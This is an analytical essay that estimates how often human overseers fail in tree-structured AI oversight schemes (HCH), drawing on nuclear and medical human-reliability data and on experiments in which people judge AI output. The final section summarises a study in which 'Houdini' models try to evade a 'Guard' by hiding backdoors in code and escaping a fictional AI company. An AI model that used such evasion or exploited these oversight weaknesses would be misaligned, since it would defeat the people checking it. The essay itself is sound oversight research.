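Even the figure of 1 in 10,000 for detection is an extrapolation. Xing and colleagues started with 12 rates. Four came from engineering judgement, including the only two as low as 1 in 10,000. The other eight were all at least 5 in 10,000. They adjusted the rates to remove the effects of imperfect conditions. For example, they divided a rate by 5 if nobody had checked the person's work, and by 5 to 10 if the task was complex. They multiplied it by at least 2 if people had been able to correct errors before the count. The adjusted rates averaged 1.8 in 10,000, and they chose a value near the lower end. The result depends on the adjustment factors, which came from their own initial estimates.

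### Errors that nobody reports

Many workplaces count errors by asking staff to report them. *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and Merchant, 2024) compared such reports with an audit of 7,785 patient records at two Australian children's hospitals. The audit found 11,302 clinical prescribing errors. Staff had filed incident reports for 36 of them, or about 1 in 314.

Other comparisons also found far more errors than staff reported. In *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors*, reviewers at a psychiatric hospital found 2,194 errors affecting 31 patients, while staff had reported nine. Macquarie University's *Study medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety* describes two other hospitals where observers saw clinical errors in 27.4 percent of drug administrations. They rated the errors in 10.2 percent of administrations as potentially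 harmful, yet staff reported none. The number of reports was also unrelated to the true error rate, so hospitals can't estimate that rate by multiplying reports by a fixed number.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a 2026 survey of 89 Italian units, compared units where a second nurse checked the preparation of all drugs with units where a second nurse checked only high-risk drugs. The units that checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors. But units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that checked all drugs. If checking were the main cause, the units with no second check should have been the most likely to report frequent errors. Differences in how many errors the units noticed and reported could explain some of this pattern.

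Errors that people correct before anyone counts them also distort the counts. In one IDHEAS-DATA set of recovery rates for errors in carrying out operations, people recovered from 93 percent of wrong screen selections but only 5 percent of one type of omission. A count of uncorrected errors would therefore include nearly all of those omissions and very few of the wrong selections, even if people made both equally often.

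The number of opportunities is often missing too. *Voluntary Neonatal Medication Incident Reporting* gives one reported medication error every 7.43 days. That would be 1 reported error in 743 doses if the unit gave 100 doses a day, or 1 in 7,430 if it gave 1,000. The National Academies' *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) found that researchers reported prescribing errors per 1,000 admissions, per 1,000 orders and in other ways, which makes their results hard to compare.

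An error rate with the wrong denominator can mislead more than an error count with no denominator. IDHEAS-DATA cites a rate of 0.00385 per flight for errors that cause accidents in general aviation (mostly private flying). At that rate, a pilot who flew once a week would cause an accident about every five years, so the original figure probably used some other denominator.

### What double checking achieves

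Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. At THERP's assumed miss rate of 10 percent for a routine check, this should remove 90 percent of the errors that a check could catch.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who didn't know how the dose had been checked compared it with the patient's medical record to find errors.

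The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 of these, or 1 percent, received an independent check. Another 92.5 percent received a "primed" check, in which one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result, and the rest had an incomplete check or none. Where double checking was required, it had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a check as without one (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Where nurses chose to double-check, the odds were 0.71 times as high.

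To compare these results with multiplied error rates, suppose that nurses working without a second check make an error in 28 percent of doses. *Interventions to Reduce Medication Dispensing, Administration, and Monitoring Errors* reports this rate for a Turkish children's ward, where observers found 475 errors in 1,686 doses.

| Assumption | Doses with an error |
|---|---|
| No second check | 28% |
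| Two independent nurses, each wrong 28% of the time, both err | 8% |
| An independent checker misses 10% of errors | 2.8% |
| The effect of a required check in the Westbrook study | 26% (20% to 32%) |
| The effect of an optional check in the Westbrook study | 22% (17% to 27%) |

If the association were causal, a required check would leave about 92 percent of errors in place. With a basic miss rate of 0.1, that corresponds to a weight of about 0.91 in THERP's dependence formula. The most favourable end of the confidence interval gives a weight of 0.69, still above THERP's 0.5 for high dependence.

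This comparison somewhat understates how well checking works, because some errors happen after the check, when a nurse gives the drug, and nurses may have skipped checks on doses that were easier to get right. The optional checks have the opposite problem, because nurses who choose to check may be more careful in general. But in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, all 29 errors that were still correctable at the double check reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong.

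Other evidence is mixed. Koyama, Maddox and Li (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only one high-quality study in which double checking reduced errors, and none in which it reduced harm to patients. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* linked double checking to a 30 percent lower risk of omitted doses, which would be a useful improvement but is far less than 90 percent.

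Supporters of double checks can reply that most of these studies didn't test independent checking. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, from the ISMP, a US medication safety organisation, accepts that good studies are scarce but argues that hospitals should still use independent checks selectively. Westbrook and colleagues can't refute this, because 36 independent checks are too few to show how well such checks work. Their results do show that it is hard to make checks independent by requiring independence.

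According to *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), nurses skip checks when they are interrupted, can't find a colleague or think the risk is low. Each nurse may also rely on the other to catch a mistake, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. Time is another obstacle. The checks Westbrook and colleagues observed took 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

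Some of these problems would be easier to avoid in a tree of consultations. Whoever runs the tree can hide the first answer from the second overseer, so that it can't prime them. Copies of one person also have no senior colleague to defer to. But hiding the first answer doesn't remove misunderstandings that both copies share.

### Situations too rare to count

Operating records can also reveal shared causes of failure. The Nuclear Energy Agency's 2025 *ICDE Topical Report* collects cases in which human failures before an accident had a common cause and disabled a whole group of similar components. Analysts don't usually model many of these dependencies, so they can use the records to find causes they would otherwise leave out, but only causes that have already led to a failure somewhere.

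Estimating an error rate takes even more experience. If a situation has arisen only once and the crew handled it correctly, any error rate up to 95 percent is consistent with that result at the usual confidence level. Investigators have studied the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima in detail and identified what led people to make mistakes, but as Xing and colleagues point out, a single event can't provide an error rate. If a situation has never arisen, investigators don't have even one event to study.

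Even a very large count can hide a rare situation in which everyone fails. Suppose such a situation arises in one air traffic operation in ten million. The controllers' record of 40 million operations would include about four such cases among its 800 errors, and removing them would lower the average error rate by only half a percent. An investigator who read all 800 reports might still notice what the four had in common.

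## Experiments on people who check and judge

An overseer spends most of a consultation reading the question, the subanswers and perhaps some advice from a machine. Errors in this kind of work are easier to count in an experiment than on the job, because the experimenter already knows which answers are wrong. In recent experiments, people judging difficult material without help were wrong about 12 to 45 percent of the time. These rates are far higher than those in THERP's tables for reading a meter, partly because the experimenters chose hard questions.

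### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search pictures for a target. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives these figures and lists later experiments that found the same effect with road hazards, luggage scans and medical images.

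Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work, spread over nine months so that cancers still made up only about 1 percent of cases. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers, or 30 percent. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half had cancer, and missed 12 percent. They knew that the second reading was a study, so the frequency of cancer wasn't the only difference. But all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary screening, so those seven were not too faint to see.

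The effect may be much larger for very rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) used records from a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage X-rays. According to APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

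In a tree of consultations, this would mean better overseers make errors rarer and so harder for the next overseer to catch. Suppose 2 percent of subanswers are bad and the overseer who receives them misses 8 percent of the bad ones. Then 0.16 percent of subanswers are bad and get through. If only 0.1 percent are bad but the overseer misses 73 percent of those, 0.073 percent get through. Making errors 20 times rarer before the check therefore makes them only about twice as rare after it. Reading an argument isn't much like scanning luggage, so the real effect could be much smaller.

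*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications on what changes when targets become rare. People could still tell targets from distractors about as well, but they needed more evidence before reporting a target. Neither expertise nor time limits made a reliable difference. The average effect may be too large, because small studies reported the biggest shifts. Telling people after every trial whether they were right also enlarged the effect, and few jobs provide such feedback.

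Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They interrupted 60 people during a long search for a letter T among Ls and asked whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between rare and common targets. If that is the main cause, an overseer who answers one question and then stops is at less risk. But an overseer who expects subanswers to be right, and every copy of that overseer, may still want strong evidence before rejecting one.

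Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was adding short periods when targets were common and searchers got feedback, but it also caused more false alarms. Whoever runs a tree could similarly plant bad subanswers.

### Judging what an AI wrote

In the experiments closest to an overseer's work, people judge an AI's answers or use its advice to judge something else. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, recruited 475 people online to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The raters could search the web and took a little over two minutes per sentence. They were right 75.1 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for an AI fact-checker.

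In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people harder questions and more time. Each person answered four two-option questions about medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, spending about seven minutes on each. Alone, they were right 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. After talking to an OpenAI chatbot, now several generations old, they were right 71 percent of the time. They knew that the chatbot was usually right, and they would have scored 75 percent by copying its first answers, which were right for three of each person's four questions.

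*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 66 law students, the best-prepared reviewers in any of these experiments. After 80 minutes of training, the students had up to ten minutes to check whether a debt collector's case file, typically about 55 pages long, met seven legal requirements. Without help, their accuracy ranged from 78 percent for the date of the last payment to 97 percent for the sworn declaration. With an AI that cited passages from the file, their accuracy ranged from 88 to 99 percent, and they worked about a quarter faster.

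Even at that accuracy, students would make a mistake on many files. If errors on the seven requirements were independent, a student working alone would get all seven right in 42 percent of files, and a student with the AI in 63 percent. Both figures would be higher if the errors clustered in difficult files. Some of the errors may also have been defensible readings, since the trained assistants who wrote the answer key disagreed with one another on 3 to 12 percent of files for the five requirements that some files failed.

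*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these comparisons, with 416 online raters and 3,957 items. The raters judged, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether an AI was being deceptive. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose tasks that AI models often got wrong.

The table compares accuracy with and without help. The first row covers only the 280 sentences the AI fact-checker was least sure about, and the help was its search results and quoted evidence. For Shi and colleagues, the human figures give the accuracy of the most common answer among three raters.

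| Experiment | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, least certain sentences | 69.3% | 60.5% | 73.3% |
| Recchia and colleagues | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Worledge and colleagues, average requirement | 88% | 93% | 94% |
| Shi and colleagues, AI suggests up to three answers | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% |
| Shi and colleagues, AI divides the task into parts | 62.5% | 63.4% | 64.5% |

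People with help did at most about four percentage points better than the people alone or the help alone, whichever was better, and in two cases they did worse.

Anthropic's earlier *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) was more encouraging. It found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI did substantially better than either the AI alone or people without it. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who continued the conversation beyond one turn were less likely to get factual questions right. They suspect that many participants succeeded by answering when they knew the answer and copying the AI when they didn't, a strategy that works only while people know things that the AI does not.

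### Slips and hard questions

Voting removes random slips but not errors that the question itself causes, so its effect shows roughly how common each kind is. If five raters in the fact-checking experiment were each right 75.1 percent of the time, independently, their majority would be right about 90 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues had an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, and the majority was right only 80.6 percent of the time. Voting removed about a fifth of the errors but would have removed more than half if the errors were independent, so many raters must have been getting the same sentences wrong.

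The chatbot experiment allows a rough estimate of how often people slipped, meaning that they chose an answer other than the one they intended. The chatbot's first answer was wrong 192 times, and in 72 of those cases the participant still ended with the right answer. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations and found four people who had apparently meant to choose the other answer and were right by accident. In the remaining 120 cases, the participant chose the wrong answer. If about 124 people meant to choose the answer that was in fact wrong, and four of them failed to, the slip rate was about 3 percent, compared with an overall error rate of 29 percent. Some of the other errors may still have come from giving up too soon. Telling half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference, but the bonus was only an indirect incentive to be careful, because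 it depended on how well an AI could imitate their questioning.

A small test with planted software bugs shows a similar contrast, although its reviewers were AI models. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, in every run. Other bugs broke insurance, tax or aviation conventions that the code didn't state. A panel of different AI models found between 0 and 100 percent of bugs, depending on the model and how much specialist knowledge the bug required. A human reviewer who didn't know the convention would presumably miss the bug too, however carefully she read the code.

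### When the AI's advice is wrong

Average accuracy can hide the harm that wrong advice does. In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters who were shown up to three answers suggested by the AI were only slightly less accurate overall than raters without help. But on items that the AI got wrong when working alone, their accuracy was 20.6 percent, compared with 36.7 percent for unaided raters. Their higher accuracy on items that the AI got right made up for most of this loss. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the conditions, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

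The raters also made mistakes that deference to the AI can't explain. They saw the suggested answers in random order and didn't know which was the AI's top answer. When that answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, they rarely chose the right one. On a test of spotting deception, they chose it in 11 percent of the cases where they picked one of the suggestions. Apparently the AI's wrong answer often looked convincing to people too.

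The form of the advice also matters. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help on sentences their fact-checker was unsure about. When raters saw its verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence, they did worse than unaided raters on sentences it got wrong. Showing only its search results and quoted evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on sentences it got right, without lowering accuracy on those it got wrong. This benefit disappeared in a later round, after the pool of raters had gained practice. In that round, showing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate overall.

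Other experiments found partial remedies. The law students, whose AI cited its sources, caught most of its mistakes. In the chatbot experiment, participants who first read arguments for both answers did better than the others on questions that the chatbot got wrong, but not overall.

A subanswer in HCH is a verdict, often with reasons attached, like the advice that misled the fact-checkers. In the tree described earlier, errors spread upward if overseers miss more than about 10 percent of bad subanswers. In the chatbot experiment, people ended with the wrong answer in 63 percent of the cases where the chatbot's first answer was wrong. That is far above 10 percent, though many of these people would have been wrong without the chatbot, and an overseer can compare a bad subanswer with nine others.

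### Multiplying a human's error rate by an AI's

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that an AI that misses many hazards can still make a scientific laboratory safer. In an illustrative example, a researcher misses 20 percent of hazards and an AI misses 30 percent, so if their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent. The argument is reasonable for lapses of attention, since an AI doesn't get tired.

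As with two human reviewers, the multiplication is correct only if the errors are independent. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, state the usual assumption formally: once the true answer is fixed, the human's judgement and the AI's are independent. They describe this as an idealised case in which neither sees the other's output. But hiding the outputs isn't enough if the same hazards are hard for both. Let h be the chance that the human misses a particular hazard and a the chance that the AI misses it. Averaged over all hazards,

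P(both miss) = average of h × average of a + covariance of h and a

The covariance is positive if hazards that are harder for the researcher also tend to be harder for the AI. Suppose a quarter of the hazards are hard, and the researcher misses 50 percent of these and the AI 75 percent. On the rest, they miss 10 and 15 percent. Their averages are still 20 and 30 percent, but the share of hazards that both miss is 10.5 percent instead of 6.

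Shi and colleagues measured this directly. Their unaided raters were wrong on 37.5 percent of items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 34.7 percent, so if the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 13 percent. Both were wrong on 22 percent, even though the raters hadn't seen the model's answers. That corresponds to a weight of about 0.4 in THERP's dependence formula, not far below the 0.5 that THERP uses for high dependence.

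Even 22 percent is too optimistic as an error rate for the pair, because it requires someone to pick the right answer whenever the two disagree. Shi and colleagues tested automatic ways of choosing in 260 configurations, which on average did 0.3 percentage points worse than the better source alone. A laboratory can avoid this choice by stopping work whenever either the researcher or the AI objects, but then it gets false alarms from both.

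Jain and colleagues had more success. When the fact-checker was confident, they used its verdict. Otherwise, they used a majority vote of raters who had seen its evidence. The combination was wrong 8.7 percent of the time, compared with 12.3 percent for the fact-checker alone. Multiplying the fact-checker's error rate by the unaided majority's would have predicted 2.4 percent.

People share errors with one another too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's finding that human teams working independently make correlated mistakes, and a model by Eckhardt and Lee that attributes this to inputs that are hard for everyone. The paper argues that a human is still a more independent check on an AI than another AI would be. Measurements by Shi and colleagues support this. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for humans and models, and 0.60 for two models. In *Great Models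 Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), more capable models made more similar errors, so the advantage of a human checker may grow.

Errors are most plausibly independent on easy items, where human mistakes are sparse and random, according to *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026). Multiplying error probabilities is therefore safest for slips and least safe for hard questions, which seem to cause most of the errors in these experiments. Radpour also warns that the most dangerous errors are those people share with an AI because they defer to it uncritically.

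An overseer can make the same mistake when weighing evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats an AI's agreement as independent confirmation, although both relied on some of the same evidence. The person counts the shared evidence twice and becomes too confident.

### Paid volunteers and careful overseers

Most of these judges were online workers not selected for their skill at the task. An overseer who was selected for skill, trained and given enough time should do better on the same questions. Practice alone seems to help, since the accuracy of unaided fact-checkers rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent between the first and last rounds.

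More time may help as well. Court staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case file. The court rejected none of the 92 requests in a sample, although Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The students, with up to ten minutes and a checklist, rejected 8 of 11 files with such defects even without the AI. They also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more suspicious. But Shi and colleagues found that large increases in the time people spent did not consistently make them more accurate.

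The choice of questions probably matters more than the choice of people. Experimenters look for questions that people often get wrong, while a large tree would include many easy ones, such as looking up the price of gravel. The error rates in these experiments are therefore probably too high, perhaps much too high, for an ordinary consultation.

These error rates may be too low for the narrower job of catching a bad subanswer. Participants usually know that some of the answers are wrong, and in the chatbot experiment a quarter were. Bad subanswers would be rare in a tree that works well, and the radiologists missed more than twice as many cancers when cancers were rare.

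## An estimated failure rate for one careful consultation

Nobody has counted how often a careful overseer fails at an ordinary consultation. HRA methods and error counts from similar work suggest a rate between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, with 1 in 100 as a reasonable working figure. This illustrative estimate depends on several judgements, explained below, and does not come from a published study.

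### A sample consultation

Suppose a well-trained overseer has four hours to decide whether repairing a town's old bridge would keep it safe for thirty years. She receives the question in writing, with ten subanswers on matters such as corrosion and traffic, and writes a one-page reply. Nobody is trying to trick her, and the question contains no special trap. The consultation fails if a panel of bridge engineers, given weeks to check her answer, would reject it.

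### Scoring it with SPAR-H

Under normal conditions, SPAR-H gives an error probability of 0.01 for the thinking and 0.001 for writing down the answer, or 0.011 in total. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to include both parts unless they can justify leaving one out. *A Practical Risk-Based Model for Early Warning of Seafarer Errors* counts ship navigation as mainly action and so starts from 0.001. An analyst who did the same for the overseer would leave out the thinking, where she is more likely to make an error.

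The analyst then adjusts for training, complexity and time:

- High training halves both probabilities. SPAR-H reserves this rating for a "demonstrated master", while anything over six months of relevant experience is normal. Assume that the overseer qualifies.
- Complexity multiplies the probability by 2 if the task has several variables and some ambiguity, and by 5 if it has many variables and much ambiguity. The bridge question could be either. Writing a page is simple, so the multiplier applies only to the thinking.
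- The credit for time depends on how long an average overseer would need. If she would need three hours, the fourth hour is "extra" time and the multiplier is 0.1. If she would need only an hour and a half, the spare time exceeds the time needed. SPAR-H calls this "expansive" time, with a multiplier of 0.01.

| Complexity | Credit for time | Thinking | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0105 |
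| Moderate | Extra | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| Moderate | Expansive | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |
| High | None | 0.025 | 0.0005 | 0.0255 |
| High | Extra | 0.0025 | 0.0005 | 0.0030 |
| High | Expansive | 0.00025 | 0.0005 | 0.00075 |

The highest total is about forty times the lowest, mostly because of the credit for time, which there are good reasons to doubt. Whaley and colleagues allow it only if the analyst has separately estimated how long the thinking takes, and nobody knows how long it takes to find the flaw in an unfamiliar argument. Extra time also helps a control-room crew partly because new instrument readings keep coming in. At Halden, the faulty gauges became easier to spot as the accident went on, but the overseer's ten subanswers will not change over four hours of study.

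Under SPAR-H, an overseer with expansive time is also more likely to write the answer down incorrectly than to reach a wrong one. That is hard to believe when the question is about a bridge's next thirty years. Without any credit for time, the estimate is between 0.01 and 0.03.

Overconfidence could also cancel her other advantages. Whaley and colleagues count it as reduced fitness for duty, which multiplies the error rate by 5, so an overconfident master would do worse than a person with ordinary training.

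### Scoring it with HEART

HEART's result depends mainly on which task type the analyst chooses. *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021) lists the base rates with their 5th to 95th percentile bounds. Four of the task types could apply to the overseer. The last column below adds two error-producing conditions, ambiguous performance standards (maximum multiplier 5, proportion 0.2) and little independent checking (maximum multiplier 3, proportion 0.5). Together they multiply the base rate by 1.8 × 2, or 3.6.

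| Type of task | Base HEP | Bounds | With both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill | 0.16 | 0.12–0.28 | 0.58 |
| Task that fits no other description | 0.03 | 0.008–0.11 | 0.11 |
| Routine, highly practised, quick task | 0.02 | 0.007–0.045 | 0.07 |
| Completely familiar, well-designed task | 0.0004 | 0.00008–0.009 | 0.0014 |

(The lower bound for the routine task appears as 0.07 in the article. This must be a misprint for 0.007, because it exceeds the base rate.)

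The task with HEART's lowest rate is one that people do several times an hour, but the overseer has never seen this question before. The rest of the task's description fits her very well: highly trained, motivated people who understand what failure would mean and have time to correct their mistakes. The routine task fits no better. Aghaei and colleagues suggest that type for an electrician who checks that a power line is dead, and judging the future of a bridge is surely harder.

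The closest match is "complex task", which has a base error rate of 0.16. HEART's conditions can only raise that rate, and the two that apply here raise it to 0.58. This is higher than the 0.45 error rate of the unaided volunteers in the chatbot experiment, who had only seven minutes per question, so the catch-all type, with a base rate of 0.03, may be more realistic.

Aghaei and colleagues try to make HEART less subjective by asking experts how confident they are in the proportions they assign. This might improve the proportions, but the task has to be categorized first, and calling it complex rather than completely familiar raises the estimated failure rate 400-fold.

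### A range for ε

The measured error rates for judgement help rule out extreme estimates. Reactor operators in simulators got 0.8 percent of diagnoses wrong in standard scenarios and 12 percent in anomalous ones. Unaided law students were wrong on 12 percent of requirements. Xing and colleagues put the lowest achievable error rate for understanding or deciding at 1 in 1,000.

That last figure is a sensible lower limit for ε. SPAR-H's two lowest totals fall below it only because they include credit for expansive time. An upper limit of 1 in 10 is close to the rates for anomalous diagnoses and unaided law students. Some consultations will be harder than those tasks, but many will be easier. The working figure of 1 in 100 is close to SPAR-H's estimate without credit for time and to the operators' rate in standard scenarios.

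The range also resembles the usual one in nuclear power, where Whaley and colleagues expect most HEPs for actions taken after the start of an accident to be between 0.1 and 0.0001. The range estimated here is not a confidence interval. A reader could defend a lower value by trusting the credit for time, or a higher one by assuming that most consultations are as hard as the fact-checking in the previous section.

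### What the range means for a large tree

If consultations fail independently with probability ε, at least one failure becomes more likely than not beyond N consultations, where (1 − ε)^N = 1/2. The table gives N and the expected number of failures in the tree of 1,111,111 consultations. The last column gives the chance that the root answer is bad if each bad subanswer has a 0.1 chance of spoiling the answer above it.

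| ε | Consultations before one failure is more likely than not | Expected failures in the tree | Chance of a bad answer at the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 111,111 | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 11,111 | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 1,111 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 69,300 | 11 | 0.007% |

The last row uses SPAR-H's suggested minimum for a single HEP. That minimum is one hundredth of the low end of the estimated range, but it is still too high to expect a tree without failures.

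The last column depends heavily on how many bad subanswers the overseers catch. If a bad subanswer spoils the answer above it half the time, the root answer is bad 18 percent of the time even with an ε of 1 in 100,000.

### Questions without a known right answer

All of this assumes that error rates from power plants and hospitals apply to overseers. Bell and Williams would probably agree. They say that HEART suits any industry where human reliability matters and that its conditions aren't specific to a particular task or person. Analysts have used HEART for radiotherapy, railways and the transport of radioactive material.

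In most such work, however, somebody can say in advance what the right action is. *Modeling Logical Interdependencies* applies SPAR-H outside the control room to estimate how often people deviate from rules, but there too the rule defines the error. An open question may have many acceptable answers, or none that anyone can recognise. Suppose reviewers compare 100 consultations with a model answer and 40 differ from it, but the reviewers find only three of those unacceptable. Then ε is 0.40 if every difference counts as an error and 0.03 if only unacceptable answers count, a bigger difference than most SPAR-H adjustments would make.

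An overseer may also depart from her instructions for a good reason. If someone asks her which paint would best slow the bridge's corrosion and she replies that the foundations are failing, an analyst who counts departures from the assigned task would record an error. Yet the overseer's reply may be the most useful one in the tree.

Guglielmi, Paolucci and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Human Barriers in Human Reliability Analysis*, had trouble applying SPAR-H and HEART outside the industries where they are established, to the varied work of a multinational energy company. This is a smaller change than applying them to overseers. Many of the company's tasks were so complex and mentally demanding that they were hard to class as diagnosis or action. The team rewrote seven of HEART's nine task types to suit the company and combined them with a modified set of SPAR-H's factors. They also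 cite a review by Hou and colleagues, which concluded that traditional HRA methods do not suit today's working environments. Overseers would probably also need their own task types, with error counts for each.

### Teams, tools and copies

In practice, the "H" in HCH might be a group of researchers with software, reference books and outside experts to call, rather than one person. This could lower ε, since a spreadsheet removes most arithmetic errors and a colleague may notice a bad assumption. But SPAR-H's base rate for diagnosis already applies to a control-room crew, so a team of overseers shouldn't get a further reduction just for being a team. A higher rate may be appropriate for a person working alone.

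The error rate is harder to estimate when the overseer uses tools. Skogstad discusses the challenges of including AI in HRA, whose standard values mostly describe people working with instruments and written procedures. These values include no error rate for a person whose AI assistant has already drafted the answer. The safest approach is to treat the overseer and her tools as a single process and count its errors.

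Copies of one person may also make the same mistakes. Whaley and colleagues regard dependence between whole tasks as the exception, so by their standard one copy studying corrosion and another studying traffic might fail almost independently. But while a change of place or person can break a mistaken mindset in a control room, it does much less for copies who all started with the same beliefs. Whaley and colleagues also say that dependence can arise when a situation triggers a well-practised response, and copies share all their well-practised responses.

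Suppose the consultations fall into groups of 100 on related topics. One group in 100 touches on a misconception that every copy shares, and all the consultations in that group fail. The average ε is still 0.01, and the tree still has about 11,111 expected failures. But it takes 69 groups, or about 6,900 consultations, for a first failure to become more likely than not, compared with 69 consultations if failures were independent. A small tree is therefore more likely to have no failures. When a group does fail, its 100 bad answers may all agree, so an overseer who compares them may find no contradictions.

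### A model trained by an unreliable overseer

In a working version of the scheme, a trained model would replace most of the copies, so its error rate, which could be higher or lower than the overseer's, would matter more. Richard Möhn began to study this with funding from Christiano. He asked in *Announcing the Farlamp project* when amplification raises or lowers the failure rate, and so whether it always needs a separate step to improve reliability.

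Möhn adapted the software from an earlier amplification experiment by Christiano and colleagues, in which the overseer is a program that imitates a person and can consult the model being trained. Möhn made the overseer fail at a set rate and trained a small model on its answers. The model became more reliable than the overseer.

This is possible if the errors are random. Suppose an overseer gives a wrong answer 10 percent of the time, whatever the question. A model that learned the majority answer from nine attempts at the same question would be wrong about 0.1 percent of the time. But if the overseer is always wrong about the same 10 percent of questions, all nine attempts at those questions give the same wrong answer, and the model learns it.

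Möhn's result is encouraging but limited, because the tasks were easy, the model was tiny and the training was short. Möhn judged that most of the other results either confirmed how the code worked or were useless because of mistakes in the experiments. Möhn planned to move on to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of from example answers, but left alignment research in 2020. The experiment shows that training can filter out some of an overseer's errors, but not how many would remain on hard questions, where people tend to make the same mistakes.

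### Estimating oversight from skill ratings

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimate on the relative skill of the overseer and the system being overseen, which HRA methods do not rate. The paper notes that regulators set numerical limits for other dangerous technologies, such as less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor, and calls for comparable figures for AI oversight.

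They had AI models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. From the results they gave each model two Elo ratings, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win:

P(Guard wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50 percent chance of winning, and a Guard 400 points behind has a 9 percent chance. By this formula, a Guard would need a lead of about 800 points to fail only once in 100 games and about 1,200 points to fail once in 1,000. Each further tenfold reduction in the failure rate requires about 400 more points.

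Engels and colleagues then measured how skill in each game rises with a model's general ability, as rated by Chatbot Arena, a public comparison of chatbots. This let them estimate how well a trusted model could oversee a stronger one through a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the steps' probabilities of success, as in the formula for a tree without failures. The table gives their estimates when the strongest model is rated 400 points above the first overseer.

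| Game | Houdini's aim | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge of its side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hide its identity from the other players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

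Intermediate steps can make oversight more likely to succeed. Suppose a game favours the Guard by 400 points when both models have the same general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The Guard then wins half the time against a Houdini that is 400 points more able. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each step succeeds 76 percent of the time and both succeed 58 percent of the time. A second intermediate model lowers the overall success rate to 56 percent because it adds another step that can fail. If the game gives the Guard no advantage, a single step is best.

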